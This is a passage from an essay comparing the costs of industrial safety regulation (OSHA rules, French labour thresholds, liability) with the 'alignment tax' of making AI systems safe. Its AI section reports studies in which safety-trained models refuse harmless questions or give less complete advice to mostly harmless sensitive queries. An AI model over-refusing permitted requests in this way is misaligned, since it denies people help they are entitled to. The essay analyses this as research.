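| Ethylene oxide, 1984: hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde, 1987: metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |
| Power presses, 1988: metalworking | A net saving of $105–133 million a year | No saving, because nobody installed the device |

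The lead rule cost little because the smelters didn't do what it required. OSHA set a limit that it knew most of them couldn't yet meet, and gave them five years to rebuild their plants or adopt new technology. A single American smelter adopted one promising process, but that smelter went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Another process was still "on the horizon" in the 1990s. Most smelters relied on respirators and better hygiene, and by 1994 most still exceeded even the older, looser limit. Workers' blood lead levels fell, but the strict rule didn't produce the technology that smelters needed to meet it. A sharp drop in the price of lead had left them with less money to invest.

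Hospitals use ethylene oxide, a dangerous gas, to sterilise instruments. They complied quickly with OSHA's rule on exposure to the gas, mostly by adding ventilation to existing machines, and spent slightly more than OSHA had forecast. Manufacturers later introduced sterilisers with built-in controls, but only after most hospitals had adapted their old ones. The rule reduced exposure, but there is no sign that it made hospitals more productive.

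The power-press rule did the most to obstruct a new technique. A power press stamps metal parts, and the operator normally starts each stroke with a switch. An electronic sensor can instead start the stroke once the operator's hands are clear. European factories had already used such sensors successfully when OSHA amended its rules to allow them in 1988. OSHA forecast that the sensors would raise productivity by $182 million a year at a cost of $49–77 million.

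But the amendment required an independent body to certify each system, and no insurer or testing organisation would take the job, partly because they feared lawsuits. By 1995 no American factory had installed the sensors on a suitable press. If OSHA's forecast was right, seven years of delay cost more than $700 million. The loss was probably smaller, because installing the sensors everywhere would have taken years and factories had begun buying another safety device that needed no certificate. GAO criticised a similar problem in 1981, the slow approval of new mining equipment.

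### Performance standards and required devices

A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve, while a design standard specifies the equipment or method it must use. A design standard can stop firms from using a better device invented later. Under a performance standard, the inventor of a cheaper way to reach the same result can sell it at once.

OSHA limited formaldehyde in workplace air to 1 part per million and expected foundries to comply mainly by adding ventilation and enclosures. Most instead switched to resins that gave off less formaldehyde, at about half the cost OSHA had forecast for the industry. If OSHA had required ventilation, foundries would have paid more than the forecast, because OSHA had substantially underestimated the price of ventilation. The resins were already on sale, so the saving came from letting foundries choose how to comply, not from a new invention.

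The Safety Appliance Act combined the two kinds of standard. It required brakes that the engineer could control and couplers that locked on impact and released without anyone stepping between the cars, but it didn't specify Westinghouse's brake or any particular coupler. Because couplers from different makers had to fit together, the industry agreed on a standard outline, and inventors could still compete over the mechanism inside it. The Act avoided the mistake New York had made in 1886, when it required a kind of elevator hatch that didn't work well.

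Performance standards can be harder to enforce than rules requiring specific equipment. An inspector can see whether a machine has a guard, but has to measure how much gas is in the air. OSHA set the ethylene oxide limit at 1 part per million, rather than the 0.1 that some experts wanted, because nobody could reliably measure lower levels. Better instruments appeared soon afterwards, partly because of the concern about the gas. A vague standard can also leave firms unsure what to buy, as Lancashire's mill owners found when the law required them to fence their shafts "securely".

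### French firms with almost fifty workers

Regulation can also deter invention by making growth less profitable for firms. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, estimate that French labour rules reduce the country's innovation by 5.7 per cent. Many of these rules start to apply when a firm reaches fifty employees. As well as setting up a health and safety committee, the firm must then fund a works council, appoint a union representative and meet other obligations.

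A firm with 48 employees that invents a better product may have to hire more people to make it. If that takes it past fifty, it has to meet these obligations, so the invention is worth less to it than to a firm with 30 employees. Aghion and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share of firms with one dipped among those with just under fifty employees.

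Firms with 45 to 49 employees might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law. Aghion and colleagues therefore also studied how about 20,000 manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. Firms usually applied for more patents about two years later. Larger firms responded more strongly, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than their size would suggest. This is fairly strong evidence that the 50-employee threshold discourages some firms from inventing.

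The estimate for the whole country requires more assumptions. Patents rise with the number of employees both below and above the threshold, but slightly less steeply above it. Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax on profits at rate *t*, and their model links the two slopes as follows:

slope above fifty ÷ slope below fifty = (1 − *t*)²

The ratio is 0.949, so *t* is about 2.6 per cent. The exponent of 2 comes from earlier research on how quickly the cost of invention rises as a firm does more of it. In the model, a tax of this size lowers innovation by 5.7 per cent and cuts annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. After fifty years, output would be about 5 per cent lower than without the rules. In an earlier version, Aghion and colleagues put the loss of innovation at 5.4 per cent. They attributed four-fifths of that loss to less innovation within each firm, and the rest to fewer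 new firms and fewer large ones.

The tax estimate is imprecise because the difference between the two slopes is smaller than the standard error of the steeper one. Other methods give estimates between 1 and 5 per cent. The dip just below fifty employees is therefore more reliable than the national total.

Safety rules account for only part of the effect, whatever its true size. If a fifth of the burden came from the health and safety committee, and the effect on growth were proportional, the committee would slow growth by about 0.02 percentage points a year, leaving output about 1 per cent lower after fifty years. A safety law that applied to firms of every size wouldn't give them a reason to stop at 49 employees, but it could still make invention less profitable by raising their costs.

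The rules also changed what firms invented. Only patents for minor improvements fell, and the remaining inventions tended more to save labour. A firm that must pay to cross the threshold has reason to try for an invention big enough to take it well past fifty employees. If minor patents are worth less than average, a 5.7 per cent fall in their number would overstate the harm.

Studies of other labour laws have found mixed effects. Aghion and colleagues cite Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in American states that had made it harder to fire workers. But Autor, Kerr and Kugler studied the same legal changes and found lower productivity, so more patents don't guarantee more output per worker.

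### Inventions nobody attempted

Inventions that a safety law prompts are easy to find because someone sells them, but those it prevents leave no record. The chemists who developed the stripping process might otherwise have found a way to make more plastic from the same materials, and nobody can know what that would have been worth. The same problem arises in industries without safety laws, since weak demand for safer freight cars before 1893 may have discouraged inventors from designing them.

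Researchers can only estimate the inventions that rules prevented by comparing similar firms or industries that faced different rules. Patents help because they give the date of an invention, its owner and its purpose. Aurich and Dittmar compared English patents with reports of strikes in *The Times* between 1790 and 1850. Each additional report was associated with about 1.2 per cent more patents in the same industry that year. After unions became legal in 1824, textile patents shifted towards tasks done by workers who hadn't organised. A similar study of a safety law could show whether inventors had turned from faster machines to safer ones.

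Patents are a much weaker guide to how far an invention raised output. Strikes were associated with more patents of above-average quality, but not with more of the best 5 per cent, which may matter most for growth. Patents also don't show when firms began to use an invention. The self-acting mule, for example, took decades to spread. Many improvements are never patented. Only about 2 per cent of the French firms applied for a patent over fourteen years, though many of the others must have improved their methods.

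Productivity figures include unpatented improvements, and they are evidence against a large loss of invention. Output per worker in American coal mines grew about as fast after 1978 as it had before the 1969 Act. But these figures are too imprecise to show a reduction in annual growth as small as the French estimate of 0.1 points.

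## What the record implies for a safety tax on AI

AI developers disagree about the cost of safety, much as mill owners and inspectors did. Many call this cost a safety tax or alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, or roughly, making it do what people intend. The tax can range from nothing to a loss so large that the safe system is useless.

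Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described three kinds of safety tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the system worse at some task. A development tax is the money a company spends on researchers, computing and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is a delay before release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts safety methods similarly, by performance, cost and date.

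A developer can often reduce one of these taxes by increasing another. If safety training makes a model's answers worse, the company can have the model answer each question twice and keep the better answer, which restores some of the quality but doubles the computing. Leike therefore suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for it. Answering every question twice would be a 100 per cent tax, and answering a tenth of the questions four times would be a 30 per cent tax (Leike writes 40, but the model would have had to give one of the four answers anyway).

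### Lower scores after safety training

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Companies usually train a model to reason first and then to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the refusal training affects reasoning. They trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Its average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5, which was lower than its score before it was trained to reason. On one mathematics competition, it solved four problems out of thirty instead of twelve. When they instead used examples with longer reasoning before each answer, the average fell only to 56.3, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of the test questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this sequence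 of training.

The safety tax turned out to depend heavily on the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which appeared four months later, tested a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The model became about as safe as with full retraining and kept nearly all its reasoning ability.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from the wording of the examples, which other models had usually written. They had a smaller model reword the examples in its own style, then trained it on the reworded examples. The table compares both studies' results. The last column shows the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

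| Study and training examples | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 63.4 to 32.5 | 60.4% to 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, longer reasoning | 63.4 to 56.3 | 60.4% to 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, short refusals | 57.8 to 18.5 | 55.1% to 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, the same refusals reworded | 57.8 to 48.7 | 55.1% to 1.9% |

Rewording recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning with almost no reduction in safety, but a nine-point loss remained. With another set of examples, it recovered only 3.4 points. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by having the model generate its own safety examples.

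The most complete fix comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They train a model on safety and reasoning together and check whether the two kinds of training pull its weights in opposite directions. Let *s* be the change in the weights that would most improve safety and *r* the change that would most improve reasoning. If the product *s*·*r* is negative, the safety step would harm reasoning, so they replace it with:

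corrected step = *s* − (*s*·*r* ÷ |*r*|²) × *r*

Suppose a model has only two weights, *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2). The safety step would move the first weight the wrong way for reasoning. The corrected step is (0, 2), which leaves the first weight alone and keeps the full change to the second. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small steps.

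Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 in the smallest model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in the next and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 in the third, while safety scores rose steeply in all three. A model with 671 billion parameters lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test. Differences this small could be due to chance, since one of the mathematics tests has only thirty problems. The evidence rules out a drop as large as the one Huang and colleagues measured, at least for this method and these tests.

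### What the standard tests miss

A mathematics test rarely includes questions a safety-trained model would refuse, so it can miss much of the helpfulness lost to safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked four large models 1,800 questions that sound sensitive but are mostly harmless, in six languages. They put the same questions to copies of the models from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Safety training made answers less helpful, and the loss was usually greater in other languages than in English. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the gap between languages. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained model tended to give less complete and less practical advice.

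A low measured safety tax can also mean that the training achieved little. One model in the study by Huang and colleagues lost just one point of reasoning accuracy, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 per cent. Yoon and colleagues found that one model's safety tax outside English appeared low because its safeguards often failed to engage. OSHA's lead rule was also cheap because most smelters never met the limit.

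The safety tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred instruction-trained models over original GPT-3 models of similar size. In OpenAI's tests, human judges on average preferred even a small instruction-trained model over the full GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters but no such training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, so safety and reasoning can coexist. This is weaker evidence than results from retraining a single model would be, because the 32 models also differed in many other ways.

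*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the safety tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reported that a slight loss remained even with methods designed to reduce it. Both descriptions fit the results better than calling the tax unavoidable or eliminated.

### Computing and compliance costs

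Companies also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first version increased computing use by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a design that uses less computing, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small classifier adds 1 per cent to computing use and sends 5 per cent of exchanges to a check that uses a quarter as much computing as the conversation, the total overhead is 2.25 per cent (1 + 0.05 × 25).

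Anthropic's new system used a fortieth of the computing of one that ran a computationally demanding classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Because the fortieth is relative to that system, the overhead didn't necessarily fall by the same factor, from 23.7 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Testing the defences took over 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company has reason to play down the burden of its safeguards, but it also published the unflattering 23.7 per cent.

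Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If safeguards added 10 per cent to all of that spending, they would cost about $4 billion a year.

Legal compliance is probably much cheaper for a company of that size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 made large developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. If this took fifty people at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $25 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about thirteen minutes of that spending, so the fine alone gives such a company little more reason to comply than Lancashire's mill owners had.

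The best-known estimates for Europe date from 2021, before the EU added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda and colleagues, 2021) estimated that meeting the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost up to about 17 per cent of the cost of a system. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used that work to forecast a cost of €31 billion over five years and a fall of almost 20 per cent in AI investment. Renda and his co-authors objected that the 17 per cent applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work, and that most AI systems weren't high-risk. Their objection relates to the first of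 the five premises, because a law doesn't add the cost of something a firm already does.

### How quickly falling prices make up for an overhead

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the time needed to make up for an overhead is:

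years = log(1 + overhead) ÷ log(13)

For an overhead of 10 per cent this gives 0.037 years, or about two weeks. For an overhead that doubles costs, it gives a little over three months. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table applies both of these rates as well as the one used here.

| Overhead | New performance level (75-fold a year) | Average (13-fold) | Two-year-old level (4.7-fold) |
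|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 days | 14 days | 22 days |
| 23.7% (Anthropic's first classifiers) | 18 days | 30 days | 50 days |
| 100% | 59 days | 99 days | 163 days |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of 5- to 10-fold a year, at which recovering from a 10 per cent overhead would take two to three weeks.

The calculation shows that a company with the overhead can offer today's performance at today's price after two weeks. Its rivals' costs also fall during those two weeks, so a rival without the overhead stays 10 per cent cheaper, or equivalently two weeks ahead. This level effect would be minor for society as a whole, but Leike thinks that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive for a single company, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. A rule that applies to every competitor removes this disadvantage, which is partly why some large mill owners wanted inspectors.

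The 13-fold figure covers only the cost of using models on tests of mathematics, science and games, not the cost of training them or of finishing a real job. If a company's staff have to check each answer, its total costs would fall much more slowly. Part of the decline may come from AI companies charging a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up.

### When a delay compounds

Falling prices don't shorten a delay. If a safety test takes three months, the product arrives three months late however cheap computing becomes.

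Researchers have measured how long safety work delays a model much less than they have measured its effect on scores or the computing it uses. Huang and colleagues' safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, but that excludes the time spent writing the examples and testing the result. Leike reports that OpenAI first took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, but could later do it in about three by reusing code and data. He warned that this time saving might not last, since more capable models would eventually need new methods.

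A delay matters more if AI speeds up AI research, because a company would then miss more progress in the same number of months. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every year. The AI of a company three months behind its rival would score 16 per cent lower on that measure. If AI research tools shortened the doubling time to three months, the same delay would leave the company's AI scoring 50 per cent lower.

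A rule that slows research itself is worse, because the loss grows with time. If capability would otherwise double every six months, it would be 16 times higher after two years. With research 10 per cent slower throughout, it would be about 12 times higher, a shortfall of 24 per cent. After four years the shortfall would be 43 per cent, and it would grow faster still if slower research also meant weaker research tools. A slowdown in research is the nearest AI equivalent of the fifth premise, that safety laws slow invention.

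How much a safety rule slows research therefore depends heavily on the point at which it applies. A three-month test before public release needn't slow research if the developer's own staff can keep using the model, although some of the danger may come from that internal use. Requiring a person to approve each step an AI research agent takes would slow research directly. The closest historical parallel is the methane check in American coal mines, which reduced output more at the faster machines. A ten-minute human check adds 50 per cent to the time an agent takes to finish a twenty-minute task, but would add only 2 per cent if a person took eight hours to do the same task.

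### What carries over from factories

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most general argument for using the industrial record. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also think competition that sacrifices safety is an old problem with known remedies. Their examples include mining and the garment industry, where companies skimped on safety because others bore the consequences. If they are right, a few months' delay matters little and legislators can learn from accidents as they happen.

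Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have adopted AI quickly even in sensitive work, and that AI could greatly speed up its own development. The disagreement is largely about speed, and the industrial record can't settle it because factory machines didn't design their own successors.

Some lessons depend less on speed. Forecasts of ruin from people who would have to pay for safety have a poor record, as Senior's last hour and the vinyl chloride rule showed. The AI case fits this lesson less neatly, because Huang and colleagues measured a real loss and had no obvious interest in exaggerating it, but the loss still shrank within months once researchers tried other methods. The Coal Act is a large exception, since it probably did cut underground productivity by about a fifth. A forecast deserves more attention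 if it identifies which task a rule will interrupt and how often.

Safety also tends to be less of a burden when engineers design it in from the start. Connecticut's factories mostly got guards by buying new machines that already had them, and the AI results are similar. The large losses came from adding safety training to a finished reasoning model, while Sun and colleagues lost almost nothing by training for safety and reasoning at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervenes even earlier, adding examples of well-behaved AI to the text a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it reduces performance only slightly and is easy to add.

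The parallel is limited because a gear cover works as well on next year's lathe as on this year's, whereas nobody can be sure that a training method will keep working on a much more capable model. AI developers may therefore have to pay part of the design cost again with each generation of models.

### Liability, insurance and rules

The blogger Jason Crawford argues for liability in *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay on how American factories became safer. In his account, workers' compensation raised the price of a fatal accident from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand, so companies hired engineers to prevent accidents instead of lawyers to contest them. The engineers designed locks that kept a machine from starting until its guard was in place, and levers that switched a machine off if someone bumped them. Injuries per hour worked in steel fell by 88 per cent between 1907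 and 1939. Crawford concludes that lawmakers should put a price on harm and let companies find the cheapest way to avoid it. He quotes Aldrich's remark that it was almost impossible to write safety laws specific enough to enforce but flexible enough to suit every factory.

The evidence on compensation is more mixed than Crawford suggests. Compensation laws were associated with fewer deaths from machine accidents but more deaths in coal mines, and in Germany and Ontario, inspectors and rules seem to have contributed much of the improvement in safety. Crawford acknowledges that liability looked effective partly because American states barely enforced their factory rules.

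Readers of the essay's LessWrong version, *How factories were made safe*, raised other objections. One complained that it offered no way to decide how much safety is enough. Another asked how to apply it to AI, and thought the factory reforms had worked because the problem was solvable and the people who could solve it had a direct financial reason to. A reply, apparently from Crawford, put the employers' cost at a few per cent of payroll, which is broadly consistent with the German and American premiums, and doubted that it would have slowed innovation much.

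Liability can give AI companies the financial reason, but only for harms they could pay for. The economist Steven Shavell described this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $1 million, and a 1 in a million chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10,000 from the accident and $1 million from the catastrophe. A company worth $50 billion can pay at most a twentieth of the catastrophe's damage, so its expected cost is only $10,000 for the accident and $50,000 for the catastrophe. It has little reason to spend more than that $60,000 on safety.

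Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. In this example, an extra $95 million per accident would close the gap, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying it is an expected cost of $950,000. But a court would have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk, and the small accident would have to come from the same flaw that could cause the catastrophe. If no such accident happened before a catastrophe, courts would never award these damages.

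Insurance has a related weakness, because insurers learn from accidents and AI catastrophes may be too rare to learn from. Crawford credits insurers with spreading good practice, since they saw accidents at many firms and inspected their customers' factories. They could do this because accidents were common. Even with thousands of accidents to learn from, German associations struggled to price gun-drilling correctly. If an AI catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of twenty years without one is 98 per cent. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, the figure is 99.8 per cent. After twenty years without a catastrophe, an insurer could hardly tell these risks apart, although the fair premium for the first is ten times that for the second.

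### Where AI may differ

Rarity also weakens the case for waiting. Lawmakers could amend a factory rule after it failed, and New York's inspectors learned from elevator hatches that didn't work. The most serious harms that people fear from AI might allow no second attempt, which would justify spending more on prevention than accident records alone support, though it wouldn't make prevention cheaper.

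Many of the people AI could harm have no dealings with the company responsible. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, never agreed to anything with the developer. Factory workers could ask their employers for higher pay to do dangerous jobs, so a commenter on Crawford's essay doubted that factory accidents were an externality (a cost that falls on outsiders). American wages did adjust to compensation laws, which suggests that pay took some account of risk. Developers also can't count on their customers to demand safety. Leike notes that image generators with fewer restrictions became more popular than OpenAI's, though they differed in other ways too. Crawford found a similar indifference among the workers at risk, since only eleven of more than 50,000 recorded strikes in the American building and coal trades in the 1880s and 1890s were directly about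 safety.

The methods are also less mature. A mill owner in 1855 could buy a strap-hook and see whether it caught the strap. An AI developer can measure how often a model gives harmful answers to test questions, but a low rate doesn't prove that the model will behave well when it has more freedom or faces a situation nobody tested. The closest precedent is OSHA's lead rule, which set a limit that most smelters had no practical way to meet. A law that required AI developers to prove their models safe today could have the same result, or could stop development until someone found a way to do so. Such a pause might be justified, but the factory record gives no basis for estimating how long it would last.

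Finally, AI companies and governments are racing one another, and no legislature can bind them all. British mill owners made the same complaint about foreign rivals, and the forecast that they would lose their export markets proved wrong. But a cotton mill with slightly higher costs could keep selling for decades, and being second to a new loom did no lasting harm. If being first to a powerful AI system brought a lasting military or commercial advantage, a delay of a few months could matter far more than a 10 per cent rise in costs. Leike observed that companies in a highly competitive market can't take on a large alignment tax unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them, as Parliament could for every mill in Britain.
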